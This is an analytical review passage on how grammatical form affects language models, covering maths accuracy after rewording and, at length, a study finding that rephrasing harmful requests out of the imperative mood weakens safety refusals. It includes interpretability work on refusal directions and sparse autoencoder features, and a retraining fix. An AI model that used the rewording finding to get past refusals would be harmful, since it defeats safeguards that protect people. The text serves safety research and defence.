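D is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, and I is the number of these words that stand between grammatically linked words. S is the largest number of grammatical expectations open at once, and L is the length of the problem. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has a D of 5 and, by the researchers' count, an I of 1, because "12" separates "brushes" from "horses". If S were 2, the score would be 1/5 + 2/6 + 5, or about 5.5.

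In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the problems that models got wrong scored 2.8 to 5.2 points higher on average than those they got right. The difference was significant for all five models. It was smaller in two of the other sets and mostly absent in the fourth, MultiArith.

D dominates the score and grows with every added noun or number, although Williamson and colleagues describe the score as independent of length. Longer problems often need more steps, so a high score may reflect harder mathematics instead of harder grammar.

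The researchers then took each problem a model had failed, found one with similar grammar that it had solved, and had LLaMA-3 rewrite the failed problem in the solved problem's form. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0 | 35.7 | 15 |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 46.0 | 13 |
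| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.7 | 22 |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5 | 88.9 | 28 |

Rewording fixed some errors in every model, but most remained. These gains don't show that familiar grammar helped, because the researchers reworded only the problems that the models had failed, so accuracy could not go down. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving any problem in any wording. It would fail about 400 problems out of 1,000, and it would solve about 240 of those after rewording, even if the new wordings were no easier. A fair test would also reword the problems that the model had solved, and would reword some failed problems without making their grammar more familiar.

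The rewrites sometimes removed distracting details as well as simplifying grammar. One reduced a story about a birthday trip to the circus to the number of tickets and their price. Granite and Mistral gained most on MultiArith, by about 15 points each. The MultiArith problems they had failed were slightly less complex than those they had solved, so their gains probably did not come from reduced complexity.

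*Hallucination-R1* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the complexity explanation. When rewording factual questions changed a small Qwen model's answers, the harmful rewordings were similar in length and grammatical depth to the harmless ones. This leaves open whether the harmful rewordings used less familiar wording.

More recent mathematics results suggest that wording still matters, but less for strong models. *Magenta* (2026) tested two models on reworded problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult school competition. Accuracy fell from 90.0 to 86.7 percent for a model with 375 billion parameters, and from 80 to 70 percent for one with 7 billion. The competition has 30 problems, so these drops equal one problem and three problems. Both models scored 100 percent on both versions when a system checked their reasoning with the proof checker Lean. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude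 Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on 1,000 school problems when the researchers changed details such as names and numbers. Memorized problems therefore explain little of its success, but the test did not measure the effect of unfamiliar grammar, because the sentences kept their form.

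## Sentence form inside the refusal mechanism

Safety training should make a model refuse a harmful request because of what it asks for, however the user words it. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, then searched inside a model for features that make refusal depend on sentence form. Their search is the closest existing test of whether a localizer can find the parts of a model that respond to form when they should respond to meaning.

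### Refusal in 16 models

The researchers started with 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones that sound harmful, all in the imperative mood, as in "Open the window". They used a language model to rewrite each request in seven other grammatical forms and checked samples by hand. They tested 16 open models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Refusal depended on grammatical form in all 16 models. A request counted as a failure if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. The same form had the highest failure rate in every model, which would be very unlikely if the differences were noise. Its rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than the rate for imperatives. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the gap grew with size.

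Counting ten attempts makes the gap look larger than it would in a single conversation. If a model fails 1 percent of the time on one form and 10 percent on another, its chances of failing at least once in ten attempts are about 10 and 65 percent. In Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers used for their later experiments, the gap was 60 points over ten attempts and 24 points when the model gave only its most probable answer. The researchers tested only English requests and none of the leading closed models.

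### Recognizing harm

A model might answer a reworded request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. To distinguish these, Klerings and colleagues used a centroid probe. They averaged a model's activity over all the tokens of a request, then computed the mean for harmful requests and the mean for benign ones. The score for a new request with activity h is

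score = cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, benign mean)

where cos is cosine similarity. If the average score across layers is positive, the probe classifies the request as harmful.

The researchers built the probe from imperative requests only. It classified about 70 percent of new requests correctly, whether or not they were imperatives. They conclude that the models still detect harm in requests with unfamiliar forms, so something else must interfere with refusal.

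This is plausible, but 70 percent is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The models' own refusals separate harmful from benign requests better. Gemma-2 9B, for example, refused 90 percent of harmful imperative requests and 10 percent of benign ones, which amounts to 90 percent accuracy. The model must have information about harm that the probe misses, and that information could depend on sentence form. The probe's classifications also don't show changes of degree. If rewording lowered a request's score from 0.20 to 0.02 (invented numbers), the probe would still classify it as harmful, although the signal would be ten times weaker.

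### The refusal direction

To trace what affects refusal, the researchers needed to measure it inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides a way to do this. Its method subtracts a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the residual stream, and adding it makes models refuse harmless requests. Like a localizer, this method contrasts two conditions, but it gives a direction instead of a list of units. Projecting the model's activity onto this direction gives a number, R, for the strength of the refusal signal.

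Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but adding each one had a similar effect on how often the model refused. In a small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke the direction down into features of register, such as apology and polite wording. Only the feature that produces the usual first word of a refusal accounted for the causal effect. The direction may therefore represent the act of refusing more than the reason for it.

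In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, they asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally did not, even though it makes the model refuse the request itself. This is good evidence that a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful. It is only half of a double dissociation, because the harmfulness direction changes both the judgment and the refusal, as we would expect if judging a request harmful leads the model to refuse it.

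### Sparse autoencoders

Klerings and colleagues then looked for features in earlier layers that raise R. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is the activity of a layer, x̂ is its reconstruction, and f is a long list of feature values. σ sets low values to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most features at zero. In the small model from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 50 active features out of 32,768 describe a vector of 2,048 numbers.

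A feature can combine many units, so this method avoids the main weakness of a unit-based localizer. It also doesn't require choosing a contrast in advance, but somebody has to work out what each feature means. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard way to do this. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short label, and another model tests whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text.

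### The search for form features

The researchers chose Gemma-2 2B because sparse autoencoders were already available for it. They ranked its features with a method from *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, which uses the gradient of R:

relative gradient = d · ∇R

The vector d is the feature's direction, and ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to an earlier layer's activity. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and ∇R is (0.5, 0.2), the relative gradient is their dot product, 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, so adding one unit of the feature should raise R by about 0.46. The method's developers call their work preliminary and say it works best on requests near the border between refusal and compliance. Klerings and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over harmful requests the model had answered.

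They also applied a filter that was effectively a localizer contrast, though they did not call it one. Using a separate collection of sentences, they compared each feature's average activity on imperatives with its average activity on sentences in one other mood. From each of the first five layers, they took the 50 highest-ranked features that were more active for imperatives, then picked those whose labels suggested grammatical form or phrasing.

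The contrast is much looser than the one in a brain localizer. The imperatives came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, while the other sentences came from a different corpus. A feature for casual conversation could therefore pass as a feature for imperatives. A feature qualified if it showed any positive difference, however small or unreliable. The researchers also selected features by label and did not test others with similar gradients but unrelated labels, so they can't show that form features matter more than others.

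Another limitation of the gradient is that it estimates how refusal would change if a feature became more active, not whether the feature's activity differs between two versions of a request. A feature that is inactive in both versions could rank first and still contribute nothing to the difference in refusal. Attribution patching would avoid this by multiplying the gradient by the feature's change in activity between versions, and the researchers already had the matched requests it needs.

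They may also have searched too early in the model. *SLAM* (2026) reports that in a 2-billion-parameter model, features for prefixes and suffixes concentrate in the first seven layers, while features for tense and mood tend to peak around layers 13 and 14. Klerings and colleagues measured R at layer 15, so these later features could also affect it.

### Amplifying an imperative feature

The researchers focused on a feature in layer 5 labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Without any intervention, Gemma-2 2B answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests in the seven other forms. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model refused all 97. Amplifying random features at the same strengths restored refusal in only 18 percent of cases on average. Features related to instructions in a Qwen model and a Llama model restored refusal in 97 and 98 percent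 of cases, respectively.

This shows that the feature can trigger refusal, but the comparison with random features is too weak a test. The researchers chose the feature because its gradient suggested that it would raise R, and they set its strength to push R past the level typical of refused requests. Any feature chosen this way should beat a random one. A better control would use features with equally high gradients that don't distinguish the moods. The comparison also used only three random features.

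Eight other features with labels related to form or instructions restored refusal in 78 to 98 percent of cases. The one at 78 percent is labeled "queries or requests for information and suggestions", which describes questions at least as well as commands. That result is hard to explain if only the imperative form triggers refusal. The nine labels share a theme closer to asking for or giving instructions than to the imperative form.

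Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse 49 to 66 percent of the benign requests it had previously answered, depending on sentence form. The feature would therefore make a poor safety control by itself.

### A combination of form and harm

Klerings and colleagues explain the difference between harmful and benign requests with a "soft AND-gate", in which refusal requires both imperative form and harmful content. As further support, they report that three models almost never refused 60 everyday requests in imperative form. But they did not amplify the feature in that test, so the result doesn't show whether amplifying it would make the models refuse such requests.

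A simple sum could produce the same results. Suppose a model adds a score for harm to a score for form and refuses when the total reaches 7. Imperative form adds 2, other forms add 0, and amplifying the feature adds 3. The numbers are invented:

| Request | Harm score | Imperative form | Other form | Other form, feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 8, refused | 6, answered | 9, refused |
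| Benign but sounds harmful | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7, mostly answered | 3 to 5, answered | 6 to 8, about half refused |
| Everyday | 0 | 2, answered | 0, answered | 3, answered |

The sum reproduces the whole pattern without strictly requiring either form or harm. The two explanations differ on everyday requests. With enough amplification, a sum would make the model refuse these too, while a strict AND-gate never would. Researchers could also test whether harm and form interact in their effect on R, as in the four-condition analysis of brain responses.

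The paper's conclusion goes further and suggests that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal. If "syntax" here means imperative form, the claim is too strong, because Gemma-2 2B refused 603 of the 700 harmful requests that were not phrased as imperatives.

An undated forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, varied harm and sentence form independently in nine models and found almost no interaction between them. Form had a much larger effect than harm on the post's own version of a refusal direction. This difference is weak evidence that form matters more, because the harmful and neutral sentences in each set of four differed by little more than a word, while the change of form affected the whole sentence. The post also averaged activity over all tokens, which favours the larger change. Its imperatives were requests and its other sentences were statements of fact,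 so they differed in purpose as well as grammar.

### Mood and speech acts

A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as requesting, promising or naming. The imperative is a grammatical form, while a directive is a speech act meant to get someone to do something. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, illustrate the difference with "Translate the song", "Can you translate this song?" and "I need this song translated". All three are directives, but only the first is imperative. An imperative can also be something other than a directive, as when "Sleep well" expresses a wish.

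In ordinary text, most imperatives are directives, so a feature that is more active for imperatives could be tracking the grammar, the speech act or both. The researchers' filter can't separate these. If the feature tracks requests, it represents something about what the user wants and isn't purely syntactic. The failure would then be that the model represents some requests too weakly as requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered them and so must have treated them as requests at some stage.

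Brain researchers have separated speech acts from form by keeping the words the same. Egorova, Shtyrov and Pulvermüller (2016), in *Brain basis of communicative actions in language*, showed 18 people videos in which a speaker said a word such as "water". The word named an object when it followed "What are these called?" and requested one when it followed "What can I get you?" Requests produced more activity in several areas, including the left inferior frontal cortex and the premotor cortex on both sides. No area responded significantly more to naming, although the left angular gyrus showed a trend. The review *Linguistic signs in action* reports that the hand area of the motor cortex responds more to requests within about 150 milliseconds.

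The same design would work in a language model. If the imperative feature responded more to "water" used as a request than to "water" used as a name, it would be tracking the speech act, because the word has no imperative form in either use.

Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift towards indirect, implicit and fragmentary requests. Safety tests that use only imperatives therefore cover a shrinking share of the prompts people write.

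### Machine-written labels

The evidence that the feature represents imperatives comes from its label and the loose contrast between grammatical moods. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only rough summaries and say they rely mainly on what the features do. But a feature that triggers refusal isn't necessarily grammatical, since a feature that represents danger would trigger it too.

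A single feature can also have conflicting machine-written labels. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, one feature of Gemma 3 12B has a label for commands addressed to the reader and another that reads "Consistent is". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the related problem that one label often fits many features.

Features selected by a contrast often respond to particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active for text containing reasoning than for other text. They inserted a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45 to 90 percent of the features. For the remaining features they examined, a language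 model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests.

Researchers could test the imperative feature similarly, by inserting common command verbs into statements to see whether it responds, then rewording commands to see whether it stops. They could also retrain the autoencoder from different random numbers to see whether the feature reappears, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows that some features don't. Those that do are more likely to describe phrases and how words function in context, so a true feature for imperatives has a fair chance of being stable. Testing other languages would also help, since *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models share grammatical features across very different languages. A feature that responds to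 imperatives in several languages is unlikely to depend on particular English verbs.

### Nonsense commands

Klerings and colleagues did not test whether the imperative feature responds to a nonsense command such as "Florp the dax". This would be the most direct way to apply the jabberwocky method to refusal. The table shows how the feature should respond under three explanations:

| Sentence | Tracks familiar verbs such as "open" | Tracks imperative form | Tracks requests |
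|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They open the window daily | Yes | No | No |
| Florp the dax | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Sleep well | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| I need some fresh air in here | No | No | Yes |

We can't tell from the published evidence which explanation is right. Another Gemma-2 2B feature with an imperative label on Neuronpedia makes "Give", "Take", "Make" and "Get" more likely as the next word. That suggests a link with common verbs, but the words that activate the feature may be different.

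English makes the test difficult because its imperatives have no special ending. A model that reads from left to right can recognize "Open" as a likely command immediately, but it has no evidence that "Florp" is a verb until it reaches "the". Researchers would have to measure the feature at later words or use a language whose verbs have imperative endings. They would also need the usual controls for token count, and should include nonsense statements such as "The dax florped" to check whether the feature responds to all nonsense.

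If the feature passed, the next step would be to select features using only nonsense commands and nonsense statements, then test whether amplifying them restores refusal of real requests. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that sentence form itself affects refusal, because the selection would involve almost no word meaning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers newer tools for this kind of work, so the test need not be limited to Gemma-2.

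It would still not give a double dissociation. That would require a change to a form feature to alter how much refusal depends on wording without altering the model's judgment of harm, and a change to a harm feature to do the reverse. Researchers could test part of this by amplifying the imperative feature and asking the model whether a benign request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with the refusal direction. If the answer changed from no to yes, the feature would not be purely about form.

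### Imbalanced training data

To explain why refusal depends on form, Klerings and colleagues examined the data used to turn three families of models into assistants. They classified the last sentence of each user prompt as imperative or interrogative. Between 59 and 87 percent were imperative, depending on the model and training stage, and at least 96 percent were in the active voice. A model trained on such data could learn to associate refusal with imperatives, much as the OLMo-2 models in Shaib and colleagues' study learned to associate sentence templates with kinds of fact.

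Some details don't fit this explanation neatly. In two of the three families, the safety examples had a more balanced mix of moods than the rest of the data, yet refusal still depended on form. The researchers suggest that the bias in the other data outweighed this. The gap first appears in the first stage of training, yet the model with the largest gap, Apertus 8B, belongs to the family with the most balanced data at that stage. Comparing families can't isolate the cause, because they differ in many other ways.

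### Training on varied syntax

The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B, which had no prior safety training, on a tenth of an open instruction collection. About 1 percent of the examples taught refusal. One version received these safety examples only as imperatives, another in varied grammatical forms, and a third received none. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

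| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Imperative examples | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Worst form after imperative training | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Average of the other six forms | 67 | 41 | 10 |

Varied examples cut the failure rate on the worst form from 85 to 8 percent. Scores on four tests of general ability changed by less than 3 points. The drop in the failure rate is the strongest evidence in the study that training data causes much of the problem, because the versions differed only in their safety examples.

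Klerings and colleagues describe the drop from 85 to 8 percent as a reduction in the worst case, but failures on imperatives rose from 0 to 23 percent, so the highest failure rate for any form fell from 85 to 23 percent. They suggest that imperative failures rose because the varied set contained fewer imperative safety examples while the rest of the training data remained mostly imperative. Adding varied examples without removing imperative ones might avoid this. The comparison also omits how often each version refused benign requests, and a model can lower its failure rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

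The same model reworded both the test requests and the training examples, using the same set of forms, so the result doesn't show that refusal would generalize to a form missing from training. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of their added examples, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut. Researchers could check for this by leaving one form at a time out of training. They could also amplify an imperative feature in the repaired model. If this affected refusal much less than it did before the repair, that would connect the repair to the mechanism found in Gemma-2 2B.

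Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the cause, not a complete solution, because no dataset can balance every irrelevant property of a request. They also tested an existing defence that trains models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the gap between forms only from 25 to 19 points. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, address a similar problem with style by adding safety examples in common instruction styles. *HARC* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions in the model's internal activity. If models recognize harm equally well in every form, this kind of repair could help with forms missing from the training data.
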